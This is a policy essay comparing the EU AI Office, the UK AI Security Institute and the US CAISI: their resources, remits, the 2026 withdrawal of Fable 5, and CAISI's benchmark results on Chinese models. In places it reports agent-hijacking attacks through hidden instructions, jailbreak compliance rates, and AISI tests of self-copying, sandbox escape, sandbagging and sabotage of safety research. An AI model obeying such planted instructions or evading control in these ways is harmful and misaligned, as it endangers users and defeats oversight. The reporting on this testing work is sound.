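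### Whether it can test models as well as AISI

Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical. Most of the AI Office's other units do different work, such as promoting AI in industry and medicine, so the gap in testing capacity is wider than the totals suggest.

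The Office is hiring 40 more people on contracts, including technologists and lawyers. Forkast puts the resulting total at about 165, apparently based on an older count of 125. Starting from 140, the total would be about 180.

The EU AI Office has difficulty recruiting. Experts in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* say that few AI specialists have European nationality, and that many prefer the United States for the pay, or cities such as London and Paris over Brussels. AISI also pays less than industry, but it is in London and has been able to hire many specialists without the civil service's normal hiring competition.

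Budgets are harder to compare because the amended Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process. AISI's 2025 allocation averages about £80 million a year. Before enforcement began, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cited a report in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate. Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, about four times the size of the present safety unit.

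Outside experts can fill part of the gap. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, and it can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether those experts have worked for any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This is a sensible safeguard against conflicts of interest, but it may count against some of the most experienced evaluators, whose main customers are often the developers.

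### The American order and the withdrawal of Fable 5

In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump directed a group led by the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence agency, to design a framework for early government access to frontier models. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

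The order calls this framework voluntary and says it does not create any mandatory licensing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that President Trump could not have required licences anyway without an existing law that allowed them or a new one from Congress. It says the courts would have quickly blocked a licensing system that had neither.

On 12 June, days after the signing, the Commerce Department relied on a different law to bar foreigners from using Anthropic's newly released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from Americans too, perhaps because a company that sells to the public online usually can't tell which customers are foreign nationals. Both models were back on 1 July.

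The legal argument behind the ban was probably that letting a foreigner use the model counted as an export. American rules already treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. An essay in the Harvard Law Review calls this a strained fit for an AI model. A model's future answers don't exist yet, and the Commerce Department's own guidance is that potential access to technology is not a release. The department could have put model weights on its list of controlled items instead, but in May 2025 the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that would have done so.

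The government can impose export controls on a weak legal theory if there is too little time to overturn them. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging a government agency in court. Anthropic could have argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Act, but a lawsuit would probably have taken longer than the 19 days before the models returned.

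On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). This time the administration asked the company to limit access instead of issuing an export ban, and the company agreed.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Think tanks with very different politics argue that the voluntary framework amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation generally favours lighter regulation. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof that Trump's order created "de facto" involuntary licensing, as its writer had predicted when Trump signed it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

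The White House denies that it approves releases and points to the word "voluntary" in the order. In July CNBC reported that companies wanting early access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity models now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle. The developers had previously decided themselves which companies got early access. The White House again said participation was voluntary, but Constantin reported that CNBC's two sources disagreed.

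The dispute is partly about the word "licence", which normally means that the law forbids an activity until an official permits it. The White House is right in that sense, because no American law forbids developers to release a frontier model without permission, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 before the government intervened.

In practice, though, the critics are mostly right about the largest developers. After 12 June, each knew that the government could take a new model offline within days, so asking first became the safer option, even without a duty to ask. The White House used the same kind of influence when it asked developers to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.

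It is less clear that smaller developers, or those that publish open-weight models, feel the same pressure.

A commentator quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result "the worst version" of licensing, because it was arbitrary and came after release. The article also mentions a suspicion that the government wanted to punish Anthropic, after a long dispute between the two over safeguards on military use. That may have been one motive, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI had to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, though not in this way.

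### Slow rules and fast discretion

The table compares the AI Act with the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

| | EU AI Act | US export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for AI models | Yes | No specific rule for model weights since May 2025 |
| Grounds for stopping a model | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | National security or foreign policy |
| Right to reply first | At least 21 days before a fine | No general right |
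| Appeal | EU courts | Narrow |
| Model withdrawn so far | None known | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 19 days |

If a jailbreak were already giving thousands of people competent help with a weapon, a regulator that spent a month exchanging documents would be close to useless. The Commission's interim measures are meant to let it act quickly in such cases, but it has never used them on a model.

The American approach is harder for developers to plan for. A company that doesn't know the criteria can't design its safeguards to meet them, and it can't easily tell a safety decision from a political one. The public can't either, because the administration has not published the framework. A few state laws add some openness, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state.

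### What testing contributed

As far as is known, neither government acted on a published evaluation of its own. The US government was concerned about an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5, but it did not release test results showing how much harm the jailbreak made possible. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests, which would have been a reasonable ground for a limited release, but there is no public evidence that these findings led to the White House's request.

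In Europe, the AI Office made its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after real incidents and after seeing documents it thought inadequate. It didn't need to test a model to ask for more information.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the Commission to require measures against a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission could act against a plain breach of the Act without an evaluation. But if a developer had followed the rules and its model was dangerous anyway, the power to make the developer reduce the risk would depend on an evaluation by the 40 or so people in the AI Office's safety unit and whichever outside experts the Commission could find.

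## How ministers have changed what the UK institute studies

AISI has no tasks fixed by law, unlike the EU AI Office. Ministers chose its subjects in November 2023, announced a narrower list in February 2025, and put loss of control at the top in late 2026.

### The 2023 remit and the argument about extreme risks

AISI's founding paper listed effects on society as one of four areas. The UK government included privacy, manipulation, "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" in this area. It expected AISI to study some of these after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model, and suggested that AISI might build tools to find bias in training data.

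Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, similarly said AISI would explore "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme ones, according to The Independent's *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech*.

Critics thought the government was still paying too much attention to extreme risks. Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak arguing that the event neglected people whom AI was already harming, such as workers dismissed by an algorithm. Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, made a similar argument in London that week, saying that losing health cover because of a faulty algorithm is existential for an old man.

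Some critics went further and called the emphasis on extreme risks a political choice presented as science. Nobody can measure the chance of losing control of AI against the number of people unfairly refused a loan, so somebody has to decide which deserves public money. The Prime Minister also listened to the companies. The Star traces AISI to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. A developer might well prefer discussing a future catastrophe to discussing its liability for a biased product today, although that doesn't make its warnings wrong.

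Sunak's ministers conceded in the founding paper that some risks were already harming people, while the existence of others was "more contentious and polarising". They argued that AISI should do the work that universities and companies could not or would not do. Britain already had regulators to enforce equality and data protection laws, but few officials who could find out whether a frontier model would help someone build a weapon. Some extreme harms would also be irreversible, so a government can't rely on learning from the first one.

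I think that is a good defence of the choice, but it was still a choice.

AISI also had a practical reason to favour some subjects. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) distinguishes narrow evaluation, which tests the model and its outputs, from broader evaluation, which also covers the model's effects on real users and society. A tester with a few days of early access can do only the narrow kind. Many social harms appear later, when an employer or a hospital starts using the model.

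AISI did hire for its broader research on societal impacts. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *Third progress report* that Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead that research. That November, AISI still listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its evaluations.

### The February 2025 announcement

Peter Kyle, the Labour government's Technology Secretary, renamed the institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. As Kyle, in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, explained, the change involved more than the name:

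- A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes such as fraud and the making of child sexual abuse images.
- AISI would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the Ministry of Defence, to assess scientific abilities that have both peaceful and military uses.
- It would build on the expertise of the National Cyber Security Centre to study AI-assisted cyberattacks.
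- Kyle had instructed it to take a leading role in testing models from any country, whether or not their developers published the model files.

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, added that AISI "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said in the speech that AISI's staff were scientists and not "deciding what counts as bias or discrimination".

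The mention of free speech is odd, because the 2023 paper did not include it among AISI's subjects. The closest were disinformation and effects on democracy. Kyle may have had an American audience in mind. On the same day, at the same conference, the US vice-president, JD Vance, accused European governments, including Britain's, of restricting free speech.

Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, interpreted the new remit as part of a British effort to align with President Trump. Earlier that week, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign the declaration from an AI summit in Paris. Kyle talked about crime, national security and the public trust that businesses need before they adopt AI, and did not give alignment with Trump as a reason. The timing makes Meyer's explanation plausible, but a Labour government had its own reasons to want an institute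 that worked on fraud and child abuse.

### Whether these had always been the priorities

Kyle said in the press release that AISI's work "won't change". Ten days later, he told Parliament in a written statement headed AI Security Institute that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". A spokesperson for his department said that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute", according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards*.

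The first claim doesn't fit the rest of the press release, which announced a new team and new work for AISI. Kyle probably meant that nothing important would stop.

The claim about AISI's priorities is wrong about the original remit, which included bias and discrimination in one of its four areas. It is closer to the truth about how AISI spent its time, since none of the 25 posts from before the renaming on AISI's public blog list has bias as its main subject. But Meyer points out that AISI had invited grant applications on social risks, including the possibility that AI in transport or emergency services would reinforce existing biases.

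So bias was on the 2023 list, but low down. Kyle could accurately have told Parliament that it had been a minor subject and that he was dropping it, but MPs might then have asked him why.

His best argument, and a reasonable one, was that elected politicians should decide what counts as bias. A model that recommends equal numbers of men and women for a job may still reject qualified candidates from one group more often, and statistics can't settle which kind of fairness matters more. But security research involves value judgements too, because somebody has to decide which crimes to test for and how much harmful help from a model is too much. AISI could also have measured bias under several definitions and left ministers to choose between them.

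### The objections and the replies

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI's effects on society, told Meyer that the government seemed to be signalling that it no longer saw bias and discrimination as a priority. He warned that a narrower approach could leave unaddressed a range of harms that the government had promised to tackle through AISI. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias but had received no answer by publication.

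Kyle (2025) answered on 24 February in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, and named two. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports new methods for reducing discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance involves checking that AI systems are safe and responsible to use.

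This only partly answers Birtwistle. Someone in government was still working on bias, but neither programme was set up to test unreleased frontier models, which AISI could do and others couldn't. The loss may be modest, because outsiders can test a model for bias without secret knowledge once it is on sale, but they would find the problem only after people had started using the product.

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking charity Full Fact, objected on different grounds. He told UKTN that security and transparency reinforce each other, and that if the government stopped asking what data goes into AI models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. The department replied that its first job was to keep citizens safe and that it remained committed to tackling bias by supporting regulators and the market, but it didn't address his point about training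 data.

The third objection came from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the large technology companies. Its chief AI scientist, Khlaaf (2025), welcomed the possibility that AISI would examine the dangers of using frontier models in defence, but worried that superficial checks in the name of security would give these systems a "clean chit" before they were ready. AISI's published work has not done this, and it reports universal jailbreaks in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6. Little of AISI's work with the defence laboratory is public, so it is hard to judge whether Khlaaf was right about military uses.

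Another argument for a narrow remit is that it lets AISI work in depth, whereas an institute that tried to cover everything might do all of it badly. AISI has around 100 technical staff and sometimes gets only days with a model. The skills for simulating an attack on a company network are also of little use for studying discrimination in hiring.

The other argument is about political support. By 2025 bias in AI had become a partisan issue in the United States, and AISI needed American companies to keep sharing their models. If Republicans had come to see AISI as a British office for policing speech, it could have lost that access. Later events only weakly support this argument, since the White House interrupted AISI's access in 2026 anyway. But Washington backed down within weeks, and might have taken longer to do so for an institute it disliked.

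### What changed in AISI's work

AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in May 2025, is the best guide to the new remit. It sets out six areas of risk:

- cyber misuse
- dual-use science, which includes chemistry and biology
- criminal misuse
- autonomous systems
- societal resilience, meaning how well society copes as people use AI more widely
- human influence, which covers manipulation, persuasion and deception

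Two of the six areas on the list are about society, though bias is not included. AISI planned to study people's overreliance on AI, threats to jobs, and markets that become unstable when many AI agents interact. It also planned to study emotional attachment to chatbots and attempts to steer users for commercial or political ends. Meyer had reported in February that AISI was no longer watching societal risks and no longer seemed to be focusing on AI escaping human control. Both claims turned out to be mostly wrong. On human control, Kyle said in Munich that losing control of advanced AI would be "catastrophic", and in May the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote that no known technical safeguard would be reliable once AI passed human-level general ability.

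AISI said openly that its programme had changed in response to AI's capabilities and risks, "as well as government and international priorities".

The criminal misuse team did add to the institute's work. In one early test, AISI and other parts of government collected requests for help with crimes, such as embezzling money without the auditors noticing. Researchers reworded the requests many times and put them to several models, and another model graded each answer as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. The test measured whether models would answer a single written question, but not whether the advice would have worked.

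The AI Security Institute (AISI) also set up a societal resilience team, which monitors how people use frontier AI in different settings and reports the risks to the government. AISI called this a new activity for 2025, although its website had already mentioned research on societal resilience in 2024. Summerfield, whom AISI had hired to lead the societal work, was still a research director in 2026.

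After AISI was renamed, new grant money went mainly to research on security and loss of control. In October 2024, before the renaming, AISI had invited applications for grants of up to £200,000 for "systemic AI safety", meaning the safety of the wider systems in which people use AI, and it still announced 20 winners in April 2025. The next fund was narrower. According to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, it would pay for research on protecting critical industries, preventing misuse, and keeping AI under human oversight. By February 2026 AISI and its partners had also raised £27 million for a separate programme on alignment, whose first round included 60 projects.

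**Publications.** The table gives a rough comparison based on every post on the AI Security Institute's blog list from February 2024 to October 2026. Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and one-line description. Posts that cover several dangers count as "other". So do posts about partnerships, staff, tools or testing methods, unless they are mainly about one of the listed dangers.

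| Main subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, and safeguards against it | 2 | 19 |
| Loss of control, including alignment and monitoring | 2 | 18 |
| Effects on people and society | 1 | 7 |
| Bias or discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Other | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 25 | 72 |

Posts on people and society rose from 4% of the total to about 10% after ministers renamed AISI. Without the "other" row, their share fell from one in five to about one in six. Neither change means much, because AISI published few posts on any specific danger before the renaming. A different reader would also classify some posts differently, and a count of titles misses anything on bias inside a longer post. The count does show that AISI kept publishing on society after the renaming, and that bias was never the subject of a title.

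Some of AISI's later work is hard to fit within a narrow definition of security. The institute measured how much AI raises productivity in common office tasks, studied whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, and tested whether a model agrees with users too readily.

The most prominent example is a study of political persuasion published in *Science* in December 2025. It tested how well 19 language models could change the views of nearly 77,000 people on political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51%, and changing their instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both had a larger effect than tailoring the argument to the individual or using a larger model. The methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate.

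Kyle had said that AISI would not focus on freedom of speech, yet this research is about political speech. AISI can justify it as security work because a hostile government could use such a model to manipulate voters. In its agenda, AISI also suggests using its findings on human influence to understand how attackers trick people into giving them access to computers. AISI's researchers seem to have had considerable freedom within the new remit, as long as they could connect a subject to a serious threat, which would have been harder to do with bias in hiring.

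### Loss of control moves to the front

In the spring of 2026, cyberattacks were the main worry. On 15 April, days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security minister and the Technology Secretary warned companies about AI-assisted attacks and cited AISI's tests. Jarvis (2026) wrote in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* that new models were becoming able to do work that had required rare expertise.

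Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July. Manthorpe had already concluded, in *Andy Burnham's AI Question*, that Burnham and his team did not see AI as a priority in itself.

In September, opposition leaders asked Burnham in the Commons about Anthropic withholding a model from AISI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

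On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. His main fear was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He attributed his concern to a letter AISI had sent him, and quoted its uncertain judgement that AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", The Straits Times reported.

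The Prime Minister's Office announced that Burnham would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", while Britain held the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
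- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

AISI's part is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. In April, under the previous Prime Minister, Technology Secretary Liz Kendall had already promised that in July Britain would publish best practice for evaluating AI models, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

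But the July document was advice for evaluators, written by a network of mostly friendly governments. The G20 includes China and Russia, and its members would be discussing how developers should behave. AISI's scientists are now preparing material for a diplomatic negotiation, where a technically sound standard could still fail because one government dislikes it.

### Direction from above or response to evidence

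On loss of control, the evidence came before the political direction, and AISI didn't need a minister to tell it that the risk mattered. The 2023 remit covered loss of control and mentioned tracking whether AI could help create more powerful systems. AISI published 18 posts on the subject after its renaming, 13 of them before the week Burnham took office. Between the renaming and that week, it tested whether agents could copy themselves, escape from a closed test environment, hide their abilities or sabotage safety research. The 2026 incident in AISI's own laboratory followed.

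Burnham's change of mind also fits this pattern. He had planned to concentrate on other things as Prime Minister, but he adopted a concern that AISI had been working on for years. He had also been hearing about it from elsewhere. Two days before his speech, he spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, two of the three executives Sunak had met in 2023. Company leaders therefore had another chance to influence which dangers a Prime Minister took seriously, although this time he also had a public body's own test results.

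Politics explains more about what AISI now has to produce. The government chose international standards as the product and based the deadline on the date of a summit. Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency and needed a theme for it. AISI's leaders, who depend on the government's confidence, may also have emphasised a danger that suited its diplomacy. That probably doesn't explain the research, most of which is older than the diplomacy, but it could still have affected how urgently they wrote in November.

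The 2025 change looks different by the same test. Kyle supported his additions with evidence that reports of AI-generated child abuse images had quadrupled in a year and that models had reached PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. He gave no evidence that bias had become less common or less harmful. The reasons he gave for leaving it out concerned what an institute like this should do. Ministers are entitled to make political decisions like this, but Kyle presented it as a description of what AISI had always been.

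### Promoting the companies and testing them

The press release that announced AISI's new name also announced an agreement with Anthropic, under which the company and the government's Sovereign AI unit would explore how AI could improve public services and help scientists make discoveries. The government said it would seek more such agreements with leading AI companies to boost productivity and growth. In July 2025 it signed a memorandum with OpenAI that covered possible investment in British data centres and included a commitment to share more technical information with AISI.

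The government wants these companies to invest, and it also runs the institute that looks for dangers in their products. This was true before Labour took office. Sunak's ministers wrote in 2023 that AISI would "pave the way for increased adoption" of AI. They and Kyle both reasoned that people will use AI more if they trust it. That makes sense as long as the tests find nothing worrying, or only problems that the company can fix. The two aims conflict when a test gives reason to delay a product the government has just agreed to promote.

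Other industries have had this problem. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress passed a law in 1974 abolishing it and giving regulation to a separate body. In 1996, after an airline crash in Florida killed 110 people, Congress removed promoting air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration's duties. The agency still left too much of the Boeing 737 MAX's certification to Boeing, so separating the two jobs helps but isn't enough.

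AISI's position is less serious in one respect, because it doesn't approve products and so can't approve one too easily. It also benefits from the government's deals, since a government that buys AI and offers sites for data centres has more bargaining power than one that only asks to run tests. If evaluation were "insulated from industry partnerships", as Khlaaf demands, AISI would lose some of that influence unless Parliament replaced it with a legal right to access the models.

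There is little sign that the British government's partnerships with AI companies have softened AISI's published findings. AISI published unflattering results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Mythos 5 even though both companies had agreements with the government.

An effect on which subjects the institute studies would be harder to detect. When a model is found to be dangerously good at hacking, the company also gets publicity for the model's capabilities and can sell the same ability to defenders. The company gets no such benefit from a finding that its model discriminates against some job applicants. Ministers who wanted investment would therefore have had a reason to prefer tests of hacking ability, even if they were unaware of it. No public evidence shows that this influenced Kyle's decision in 2025.

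Sunak, who founded AISI, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. Former ministers must seek official advice before taking such jobs, and the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* notes that he had made numerous decisions affecting the AI sector as Prime Minister. He took the job after leaving office, so it is not evidence that he shaped AISI to suit the company, but it could give current ministers a reason to think about future employers.

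Burnham has since brought AI promotion and safety closer together. On 30 November he announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to unlock AI's opportunities and manage it safely. That could help AISI, because its warnings would reach the ministers negotiating with the companies. But the committee's members will also know how much investment each warning might cost.

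## How the US government redirected its own institute

When Peter Kyle renamed AISI, he told Parliament that its priorities had not changed. Less than four months later, Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, renamed the American institute and publicly presented the change as a break with the past.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

The American institute grew out of an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023. It is part of NIST, which has no power to regulate AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly became the institute's first director in February 2024, and by December more than 280 organisations had joined its research consortium, according to the EA Crux Project.

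President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed his own order, which called for AI systems free from "ideological bias". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025), a fact sheet from that November, lists this among the president's achievements as a reversal of "harmful Biden Administration AI policies". The institute survived because the Commerce Department could run a unit of NIST without Biden's order, but it did not yet have new instructions.

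Kelly left in early February. Later that month, Axios and other news outlets reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires still on probation. The institute looked especially exposed because it was new and had many recent hires. But the reports described a plan and don't establish how many people the institute lost.

### The instructions to research partners

In March 2025 the magazine Wired reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a revised research agreement. The earlier version had listed AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness among the skills members could contribute. According to Wired, NIST deleted all three terms and asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST also dropped work on labelling AI-generated content and asked one group to develop tests that would strengthen America's position in AI.

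Part of this is on the public record. NIST's original call for partners, from November 2023, listed safety and fairness among the expertise it wanted. Trump's January order used the phrase "ideological bias", and his AI Action Plan in July directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risks. The source for the changes to the agreement itself is Wired's report, but the changes match the public orders so closely that there is little reason to doubt it.

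Kyle had argued that politicians should decide what counts as bias, and he removed the subject from AISI's work. The Trump administration kept bias on its institute's agenda but changed which bias the scientists were supposed to look for. A researcher who wanted to know whether a model rejected qualified job applicants because of their race could no longer cite fairness as one of the consortium's stated interests.

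### What Lutnick changed

Lutnick announced the change to CAISI on 3 June 2025. "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). The complaint was odd because the institute's guidance had always been voluntary. Paulo Carvao of Harvard found the language "somewhat contradictory", because Lutnick also promised to keep AI systems secure to national security standards (Carvao, 2025).

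The new remit kept much of the old work. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines, and lead unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that might threaten national security. Lutnick's department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". That list omits loss of control, although "such as" leaves room for it.

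Three other tasks had more to do with competition between countries:

- assess American and "adversary" AI systems, how widely people use foreign ones, and who is ahead
- look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments

The last of these puts a testing body on one side of a political argument. CAISI's scientists work with the EU AI Office in the international network of institutes, but their remit includes protecting American companies from the kind of rules the Office enforces.

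Some supporters of the old institute were relieved. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, described the change as continuing the institute's "core mission under a new name" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). He was right that testing would continue. But in a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed CAISI's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, winning acceptance for American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, and helping to deploy American AI securely and protect it from adversaries. Testing American models for danger can fit under secure deployment, but NIST did not list it separately.

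### The evaluations of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results. It specified that CAISI should check the models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points.

CAISI published its first such evaluation on 30 September 2025. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, and that one American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

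The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In CAISI's simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

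Later reports covered Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. The table gives some results from all four.

| Chinese model and date of publication | Main American comparison | Worse for the Chinese model | Better for the Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Behind on almost every benchmark, and much easier to hijack or jailbreak | Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000% since January |
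| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss | Behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 on cyber and software tasks, and heavily censored in Chinese | The highest score on one of two mathematics tests |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About eight months behind the American frontier | Cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Never refused any of 10 tasks that involved writing code to exploit software flaws | Probably the best open-weight model at its release, and no public hijacking attack worked on it |

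### Who chose the subject

NIST says in its account of the first DeepSeek evaluation that the White House chose the subject. It was still a reasonable choice. American companies were already using DeepSeek's models, and CAISI can test them without anyone's permission because they are open-weight. Kyle gave AISI a similar instruction in Munich when he told it to test models from any country.

The choice also had support from both parties. In a letter to two White House officials, the Republican senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for publicising the security flaws in DeepSeek's models (Budd, 2026). Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China, complained that CAISI had recently stopped publishing on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship (Khanna, 2026). The GLM-5.2 report has no section on either. So the test most open to accusations of political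 bias disappeared under the same administration whose Action Plan had asked for it by name. This is some evidence against the theory that the White House uses CAISI mainly to embarrass China.

### Whether the tests were fair

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) sets out the method most explicitly. DeepSeek's own figures had put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's score on a public science test to check that it had set the model up properly.

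To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a technique from school exams. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model answers correctly is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a curve that converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly.

CAISI then puts the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

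The eight-month figure depends on what goes into that score. CAISI gives equal weight to cyber, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. All four models in the comparison scored at least 90% on the three mathematics tests, so most of the gap comes from the other areas, particularly cyber tasks and a private software test that CAISI built. Keeping the test private stops developers from training on the answers, but it also means outsiders can't run the test themselves.

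AISI's July results are a useful check on the cyber part, since AISI and CAISI reached similar results under governments with different political aims. AISI placed V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind closed models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of an American model from February.

The comparison of safeguards is harder to interpret. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but tested the American models as the public gets them, with the companies' extra filters switched on. CAISI acknowledged that results could differ if it tested GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's own service. The comparison is fair for a business that wants to download GLM-5.2 and run it without adding filters, but someone who uses the model through a Chinese company's website may get different protection.

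CAISI's propaganda test counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. In 2025 it showed that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of them as American models did, but it can't show whether American models favour their own government's version of events. The results also depend heavily on the language of the question. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when asked in Chinese, but only 7% in English. An American company serving customers in English would see much less of the problem than a headline about censorship suggests.

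### What Lutnick made of the results

When CAISI published the first evaluation, Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind," and that this showed why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's own report was more careful. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, CAISI wrote that including models did not "assert their superiority over any other model" and that its measurements had known methodological limitations. The tests support the finding that DeepSeek was behind, but not the claim about foreign AI. CAISI had tested only one Chinese company's products, and had not shown that a French or British model would be any more dangerous than an American one.

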